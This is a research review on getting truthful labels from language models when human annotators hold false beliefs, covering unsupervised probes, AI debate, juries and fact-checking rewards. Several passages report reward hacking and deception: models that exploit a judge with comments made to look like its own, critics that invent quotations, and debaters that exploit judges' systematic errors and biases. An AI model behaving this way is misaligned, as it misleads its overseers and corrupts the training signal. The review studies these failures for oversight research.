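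Real data don't end in "Banana", and a developer who noticed Alice's verdicts could delete them. The problem in another experiment, which closely resembles the young-Earth panel, would be harder to fix. The probes had to sort short texts by topic, and the prompt explained Alice's view of companies in general terms without giving her verdict on any particular text. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her verdicts on texts about companies, though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The probes did relatively well on other topics, so someone who checked a bad probe only on those topics would have found little wrong with it.

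Consistency may not contribute much to CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, just finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's calculation that it is 97–98% as effective as CCS. Both methods seem to pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately to remove distracting features. Canavan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with a misleading cue and found no appreciable improvement.

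Farquhar and colleagues expect other methods to have the same problem, because a model that can imitate people with definite opinions has to represent those opinions, and each person's opinions are roughly consistent with one another.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, addressed the objection by asking for more than consistency under negation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses a model's predictions and ignores its activations. It searches for a set of labels that fit together so well that a pretrained model could guess each one from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

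α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the search could score well by giving every example the same label. The search runs as follows.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others. It may be one that already has a label, which allows for second thoughts.
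3. If the new label contradicts an old one, for instance because two different answers to the same problem are now both "true", try every consistent combination and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, accept it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat until the examples have labels, then fine-tune the model on them.

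The table compares the accuracy of the resulting models with that of models trained on the labels supplied with each dataset, and with CCS.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
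| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The supplied labels are correct answers except in the third row, where each is one person's opinion. Five human annotators were about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so the model recovered an ability that their labels could not have taught it very well. Wen and colleagues write that they first suspected a mistake, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the result independently with a different model and different code.

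TruthfulQA matters most here because it includes popular false answers. Nothing in ICM directs the model to prefer the truth to popular opinion, yet the model labelled these answers about as well as one that had the answer key. A mundane explanation is that Llama's training text may have contained the test. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no access to that text.

ICM also seems to find the right sign, at least on this test. Its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose ordinary meaning the model learned in pretraining. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. They also created labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models did worse with those, even though random errors usually do less harm than systematic ones. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own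 understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are the model's own, and the model is unlikely to detect them.

ICM can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. They also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for training a reward model, which they then used to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model assigned the scores, so they measure how well the answers met the company's standards more than whether they were true.

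If the developer ran ICM on the panel's 1,000 claims, she would discard the panel's labels. The geologists' answers would probably score highest, but the creationists' answers are also consistent with each other. Suppose the model predicts each of 100 labels on the Earth's age from the other 99, and assigns it a probability of 95% when all the labels follow geology, 90% when all follow creationism, and 50% when they are a random mixture. The log probabilities add up to about −5 for geology, −11 for creationism and −69 for the mixture. A model trained on much more creationism than geology might well score creationism highest.

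*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this dependence in general terms. It treats ICM and similar methods as searches for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Its main theorem is that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. A developer who uses ICM therefore relies on the people who wrote the pretraining text instead of on the panel. This is an improvement for questions about the age of the Earth, but she needs to know some geology to recognize that.

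### Cues that outweigh the truth

Most tests of these methods use datasets in which truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which it isn't. They compared CCS, PCA, a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, several combinations of these, and methods that only prompt the model. Instead of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute, in which the model labels the examples several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

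One dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each of many school mathematics problems. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which the writer, unsure of the answer, reports what "a professor said" it was. The professor agreed with one of the two solutions at random, so the sentence gave no information about which was right. Even so, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most changed by less than 5 points when the researchers instead gave one solution extra exclamation marks, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. This is probably because language models represent somebody's opinion far more prominently than punctuation or grammar, which could make truth harder to separate from opinion.

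They also used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, each with one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated label for political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched the stance labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. This may be partly because the model, which had 8 billion parameters, didn't know the facts, since it is much easier to recognise a left-wing sentence than to check a claim about a state budget. But a method that falls back on political stance when the model doesn't know the facts still answers the wrong question, and its output doesn't show this.

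The same confusion could arise with claims about the age of the Earth, because a model can presumably recognise creationist writing from its wording. A probe that separated creationist from scientific language might look like an excellent truth probe on the panel's 100 claims. To tell the difference, the developer would need true claims that sound like a creationist's complaint, such as "Radiocarbon dating can't give the age of a dinosaur bone", and false claims that no creationist would write, such as "The Earth is 90 billion years old".

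Another dataset mixed mathematics with liberal and conservative opinions about what ought to be done, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would give very high or very low truth scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from within the mathematics. This share is 50% when a method scores both kinds of statement alike, and approaches 100% when the opinions all get middling scores. No method that lacked correct labels for the task reached 60%, which means these methods spread their scores about as widely for the opinions as for the mathematics. Some of them were still good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones.

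The results were better on one test, in which the researchers used the methods to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Only the probe trained on comparisons between numbers got above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Surprisingly, labels on claims like "fifty is larger than forty" helped detect an attack on a computer, which supports the idea that large models have some common representation of truth.

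These experiments gave the unsupervised probes an unfair advantage in one respect. Canavan and colleagues had to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", and they chose the end that agreed better with the correct answers. A developer without an answer key would have to guess, and could not tell afterwards whether her method had followed the professor.

### How far truth probes carry over

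A supervised probe can serve as an anchor for disputed subjects only if it works on subjects it wasn't trained on. The evidence for this is mixed. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues in which probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. Canavan and colleagues' own number-comparison probe did well on malicious commands but, like their other probes, followed political stance on the PolitiFact statements.

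In July 2026 the research group EleutherAI entered a contest to detect lies by language models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Afterwards it tested five linear probes on datasets ranging from plain factual lies to concealment by agents. Every probe worked very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed scores on at least one, rating lies as more honest than honest answers. This is indirect evidence about truth probes, because these probes looked for deception and a model can be wrong without deceiving anybody. A reversal is especially dangerous because the probe still separates lies from honest answers well, so it seems to be working.

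EleutherAI got better results by having a smaller, trusted model answer the question from its own knowledge and then judge the suspect model's reply. Its best detector that also used the suspect's internal states was only slightly more accurate. The group attributes part of the success to shared knowledge. In a separate test, a suspect model always replied that it didn't know the answer, whether or not it did. The trusted model's ability to answer a question predicted whether the suspect knew the answer, because language models learn from much of the same text. That overlap also makes the two models likely to share misconceptions, and the trusted model would then miss the suspect's errors.

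### Has a probe found a belief?

In 2023 the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods for finding a model's beliefs, including CCS, and reported that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models did have beliefs. A probe could learn a feature like "most people accept this" instead of truth and still pass the usual tests, because that feature matches truth on most claims and is just as consistent when a claim is negated.

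Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether models have beliefs. They rejected the common argument that a system trained only to predict the next word has no use for beliefs. They replied that keeping track of what is true may help a model predict words, just as it helped animals survive, and that whether models do it is a question for experiments. The following year they proposed four standards an internal state should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other states of the same kind, work uniformly across subjects, and affect what the model does.

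The probes that reverse on new datasets do badly on uniformity. There is better evidence that some of these states affect behaviour. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model could have known were wrong. Asked for a politician born in New York City, for example, a model might name Hillary Clinton, although it gives a different birthplace when asked about her separately. Yang and Jia collected such answers from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and let each model continue writing. No model took back its answer more than a quarter of the time.

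Yang and Jia then trained probes on unrelated trivia questions and applied them to these answers. The probes' scores tracked whether a model retracted an answer, but corresponded poorly to whether the answer was correct. Wrong answers that the model did not retract got high scores, much as correct answers did. The researchers also shifted the models' activations along the line between the average activations for correct and incorrect trivia answers. Shifting them towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Shifting them towards "correct" almost eliminated retractions.

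This is good evidence that the state affects the model's behaviour, since the researchers found it with one set of questions and used it to change behaviour on another. They describe it as the model's internal belief about its answer. A sceptic could instead call it a readiness to stand by what the model has just written, because the model had the information that would have exposed the error and the probe's score did not reflect it.

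Neither description helps the developer much with the age of the Earth. If fine-tuning on the panel's labels has led the model to treat 6,000 years as correct, a perfect belief probe would give 6,000 years. A lie detector wouldn't help either. The contest that EleutherAI entered counted a statement as a lie only if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave when not pressured to lie, and this model would give 6,000 years then too. The developer would do better to probe a copy of the pretrained model saved before that fine-tuning, using claims from outside geology to determine which sign of the probe's output means true.

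## Can judges with false beliefs be helped to judge correctly?

A developer who can't read the age of the Earth from a model's activations could try to improve the panel's judgement instead. A young-Earth believer who marks a geologist's answer wrong may never have heard a good case for it, and a language model could make that case to her. But a model can also argue well for a false answer, and she may be unable to tell that it is false.

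### Two advisers or one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so the honest side would usually win. The developer uses the verdicts as labels or rewards, so more accurate verdicts would make the training data more accurate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which is the answer that training would favour.

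Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, wrong about half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) treats consultancy as a simulation of ordinary preference training, where nobody argues against the answer the rater is reading. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tests judges without any help, which shows how much they already knew.

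Early successes with debate involved judges who lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see, and people judged the debates more accurately than AI models did. Those judges had no reason to prefer either answer before the debate began, but a young-Earth believer judging a debate about the Earth's age does, and she may reward the debater who agrees with her.

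### Sceptics judge claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who held sceptical ones. Each judged factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultancy adviser, and could cite reference sources in both roles. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after.

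| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points. Mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a statistically significant difference. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). That figure compares debate with consultancy, although the paper's abstract gives it as the sceptics' improvement (4.7%).

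Consultancy did badly because judges tended to follow the adviser. When mainstream judges had the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 77.5% of them switched to it. But only 39.5% of mainstream judges who had the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it. Sceptics resisted false advice better, with 60.9% keeping a correct answer. In a debate, the other side could point out what a misleading argument had left out.

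Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. They were still overconfident after debate, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

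Very confident judges were harder to correct. Among those who started at least 70% sure, debate turned 33% of wrong answers into right ones and 13% of right answers into wrong ones. For consultancy, the figures were 42% and 27%. Debate's main advantage for these judges was that it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones.

The sceptics are a poor stand-in for the young-Earth panel, because they were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before any help. The claims were more specific than the views that divided the groups. For example, someone who distrusts masks has no reason to reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with unorthodox views on a subject, but it provides less evidence about people whose views lead them to the wrong answer.

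### Judges whose beliefs mislead them

Carro and colleagues came closer to that case in experiments with 507 people. They chose ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. They wrote specific claims that fitted either the false belief or the true one. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claim, with three turns each of at most 100 words.

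Judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. It changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

More than half of the 16-point gain could have come from confusion, because the judges started below chance and guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. In a related experiment, judges heard a debate on one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. If this improvement is real, it suggests that debate can change the general belief as well as the answer to one question, but the evidence is weak.

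Anything that makes people change their answers will tend to help a group that is mostly wrong. Suppose the young-Earth panel changed its answers at the rates that Rahman and colleagues found among very confident judges. On the Earth's age, 30 of every 100 judges start out right. After debate, 26 of them would still be right and 23 of the other 70 would have joined them, for a total of 49. Consultancy would do slightly better, with 51, even though its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Either result would be a real improvement on 30%, where the labels favour the false answer, but labels that are right about half the time favour neither answer.

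Young-Earth believers might also change their minds less often than these judges did, because many of them hold the belief for religious reasons. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than confident people, though this difference was not statistically significant.

A developer could keep only the verdicts that judges are sure of. In the pooled debate and deliberation results, 61.3% of verdicts after debate were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This filter would be risky on the young-Earth panel because the most confident judges may be the firmest believers, and the developer couldn't tell whether they were without an answer key.

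### AI models as judges

People are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge the debates. In Carro and colleagues' tests, most commercial models already knew the answers to most questions, and debate had mixed effects on them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

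To imitate judges with false beliefs, the researchers told models to adopt a true or false general view of each subject. When assigned a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned view but to revise it if they met strong reasons, so the results may partly show how each model handled conflicting instructions.

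Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debate, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. But the AI judges agreed with the people they were imitating on only about two-thirds of the claims. They may have done well partly because they failed to imitate the people's mistakes. If so, we can learn less from their results about how debate affects people with false beliefs.

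A critic can only help a judge if it knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped a weak AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments with people and found that some of the apparent success of simple oversight methods probably came from knowledge that the human judges had and the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

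### Errors a debater can rely on

In these experiments, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend. A debater trained to win could also learn which mistakes its judge makes. Irving (2025) points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a developer can correct for a judge's random errors by asking enough times, but has to design the debate itself to withstand systematic ones.

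The danger is greatest in recursive debate, which *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes as a way to judge harder questions. The debaters break a question into simpler ones that a person can settle. Suppose the age of the Greenland rock depends on 20 simpler claims. The judge is right about 19 of them but firmly believes that radioactive decay was much faster in the past. She is 95% accurate over the 20 claims, yet a dishonest debater who knows about this belief can steer every debate to the rate of decay and win. If she instead made random slips on 5% of questions, the debater couldn't plan around them, and taking the majority of three answers from her would give the right answer 99.3% of the time.

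According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in a 2026 paper that systematic errors like this could let dishonest debaters win. They call this judge hacking. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk because it treats all questions as equally likely, whereas the debater chooses which questions come up. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Preference training has already produced models that mislead raters in this way.

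Human judges make mistakes that a debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). In most debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to trust longer answers or technical language. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also told the debaters to argue this way, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce the same behaviour.

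The order of speaking made an even bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A developer who knows about this bias can cancel much of it by running every debate in both orders. This won't correct for a judge's belief that the Earth is young, because the judge will favour the young-Earth side in either order.

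### Diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest replacing the single judge with a jury whose members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five jurors is consistently wrong about exactly one of the 20 claims behind the rock's age, chosen at random for each juror. To win a majority vote, the dishonest debater needs a claim that at least three jurors get wrong. Such a claim exists only about 2% of the time, whereas a single judge always has a mistaken belief to exploit. If all five jurors have the same false belief about radioactive decay, the jury is no better than one judge.

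The developer therefore needs jurors who differ in the beliefs that matter for the question. If she drew nine people at random from the population in the 2009 survey, where 18% thought the Earth was less than 10,000 years old, most of the nine would believe this only about 1% of the time. Random selection works here because most people in that population reject the false belief. If most people held it, Condorcet's theorem implies that a bigger random jury would be more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

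When Carro and colleagues combined individual human verdicts into group votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest that people reached under any method. Most of this improvement seems to come from the debate rather than from combining the verdicts, because 61.3% of individual verdicts in the pooled results were already right. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

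The researchers used AI juries to vary diversity deliberately. In uniform panels, every juror was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, but some had a true view of the subject and others a false one. During discussion, jurors in the minority often gave way to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Panel | Correct minority jurors who switched | Incorrect minority jurors who switched |
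|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 jurors | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 jurors | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 jurors | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 jurors | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-juror uniform panels, correct minority jurors gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they reported more confidence. Requiring everyone to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Diverse panels, which used different models with different personal backgrounds, showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-juror diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

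This is the best evidence so far that diversity helps, but the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helps. Jurors differed in their underlying model and their assigned background, and the diverse panels were more accurate from the start. The difference between uniform and diverse panels was clear only with seven jurors, and expanding panels from three jurors to seven didn't reliably help any kind of panel. The researchers didn't test simple voting in diverse panels, although voting had done better than discussion in uniform ones.

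Different models may also share too many mistakes to make a good jury. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the strongest models mostly failed on the same questions. Giving models different names and backgrounds won't remove misconceptions they all learned from their training text.

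### Training a model through debate

The studies with human judges measured the judges' verdicts but didn't train any model on them. A modest gain in accuracy might disappear once a model is trained to win, or grow if the contest keeps exposing the model's mistakes. The best test of this so far used an AI judge and mathematics problems.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate training, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favored the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers did not train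 the judge, and they used the correct answers only to measure results.

Under ordinary training, rewards kept rising while accuracy reached a peak and then fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. With a critic present, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That matters to a developer without an answer key, who can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop training.

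Peak accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

These results depended on limiting what the critic could write. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

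Even with the limit, the critic didn't learn to advise the judge honestly. It learned to point out real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack them because it got more reward when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by reducing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and accused the solution's author of misreading the problem. Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the author also wrote in capital letters and made accusations.

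Kenton and colleagues report a less favourable result from Wells and colleagues, who also trained models through debate on mathematics at about the same time. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells's group to weaken the model artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning.

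A young-Earth panel would be harder to correct than this judge. A word limit wouldn't remove its bias, which isn't towards length, and a critic could win without inventing anything very elaborate. If the model answered that the Greenland rock was 3.8 billion years old, the critic could tell the panel that radiometric dating rests on assumptions nobody can check, and most of them would agree. If the model answered 6,000 years, a critic defending the true date would usually lose. The model and the critic would then both learn that the false date is easier to defend.

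## What can replace or correct the annotator's verdict?

If arguing with the young-Earth panel doesn't work, the developer can get verdicts on the Earth's age elsewhere. She could compare the model's claims with an encyclopedia, check them by calculation, wait for an event that tests them, or ask another model. She could also keep the panel's labels but give less weight to those she distrusts. These methods can correct the panel only if they rely on something independent of its beliefs, and some of them don't.

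### Checking claims against reference texts

People often want whole paragraphs from a language model, and these can mix true claims with false ones. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short biography. The team automated the checking, using Wikipedia as the reference.

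1. Ask the model for several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. Have a smaller model check whether Wikipedia supports each claim.
4. Score each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
5. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, mark the one with the higher score as preferred, then train on these pairs with DPO.

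Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set could supply up to 13,320 comparisons without any annotators. The resulting model had a 58% lower error rate in biographies, and a 40% lower one in answers to medical questions, than a version of Llama 2 trained on human preferences. These models are long out of date, but later methods still split answers into claims. A preferred answer can contain false sentences, which ordinary DPO reinforces along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead trains only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers.

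Researchers have since moved to reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model produces them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the reward

F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0),

where T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that web search results support, and a and b are weights. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third is there because a model can be accurate and detailed without answering the question. In an early run, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

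The table shows what happened when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different parts of this reward.

| What the reward counted | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | How often a judge preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

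The most accurate model gave the least useful answers, because it padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in the final test, in case the trained model had learned one checker's quirks, but no humans verified the results.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. It is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. Training Qwen3-8B this way reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. A reward based on the share of supported claims reduced the share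 of false claims nearly as much, to 40.6%, but the model's score for general chat fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses these two kinds of reward as its standard comparisons.

Counting supported claims and looking for contradictions handle gaps in the sources in opposite ways. Suppose no web page gives the age of an obscure outcrop in Greenland. A model that states the correct age gets no credit if the grader counts supported claims. If the grader looks for contradictions instead, the model gets full credit even for a wrong age.

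Errors in the sources also affect both rewards. Tian and colleagues caution that their method needs relevant, high-quality texts and a reliable checker. The search for texts can introduce errors too. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their web pages by searching for the answer already paired with each prompt in their dataset. If the young-Earth panel had written those answers, a search for "the Earth is 6,000 years old" could easily return creationist pages, and the checker would then penalise the model for giving the true age.

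### Calculation, code and proof

A program can check some answers without consulting any text. It can compare a number with a computed result, run code against tests, or confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Developers use the resulting scores, called verifiable rewards, in reinforcement learning. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues note in *Future-as-Label* (2026) that this approach has worked very well in mathematics and programming but is limited to problems a program can settle during training.

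The age of a rock is partly a calculation. Uranium-238 decays into lead-206 at a rate of about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. If a crystal contained no lead when it formed and has lost none since, then

age = ln(1 + lead/uranium) / decay rate.

A crystal with 0.80 atoms of this lead for every atom of uranium is therefore about 3.8 billion years old. A program can check whether a model calculated the logarithm correctly, but not whether the laboratory measured the ratio correctly or whether the decay rate has always been the same. If a believer who thinks uranium once decayed 630,000 times faster puts that rate into the formula, she gets about 6,000 years, and the program would accept her arithmetic too.

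The reward in this case depends on arithmetic and the measurements the developer supplies, so any error in the measurements affects the reward. Programming has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to write faulty code that passes a weak set of tests.

Training on checkable problems doesn't seem to make models more accurate about other things. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1's share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's. The researchers suspect this is because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code. But the four models are old, and the comparison can't rule out other differences in training as the cause.

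### How events turn out

Some questions that no program can answer today will have a known answer next month. Turtel and colleagues used such questions to train a model to forecast. They generated 5,620 yes-or-no questions from news articles and kept 5,120 for training. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't. The model made four attempts at each question, and training strengthened the attempts that scored above the average of the four.

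With this reward, a model does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% earns an average of −0.61, while a forecast of 90% earns −0.76, because the extra penalty when the event doesn't happen outweighs the gain when it does.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B and tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%, to 0.179. Its calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell by about half. On questions the researchers had generated, the Brier score improved less, from 0.243 to 0.198. The researchers all work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company that generated the data.

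Other groups have extended the method. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions for eight days in a row and reports better forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find its own evidence on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to search less. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better), which is practically a tie.

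The details of the algorithm can undo some of the benefit. Bereket and Leskovec, cited in *AlphaBet* (2026), found that a common step in reinforcement learning, dividing scores by their spread within each group of attempts, can make forecasts overconfident. Turtel and colleagues left this step out. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model may have read the outcome of an old question in pretraining. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by using only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

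The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Turtel and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decide what had happened. Gemini never saw the forecasts, so they argue that its mistakes add noise but don't let the trained model influence its own reward. But the mistakes may not be random. If newspapers consistently misreport a certain kind of event, training will reward the model for predicting what newspapers report rather than what happened.

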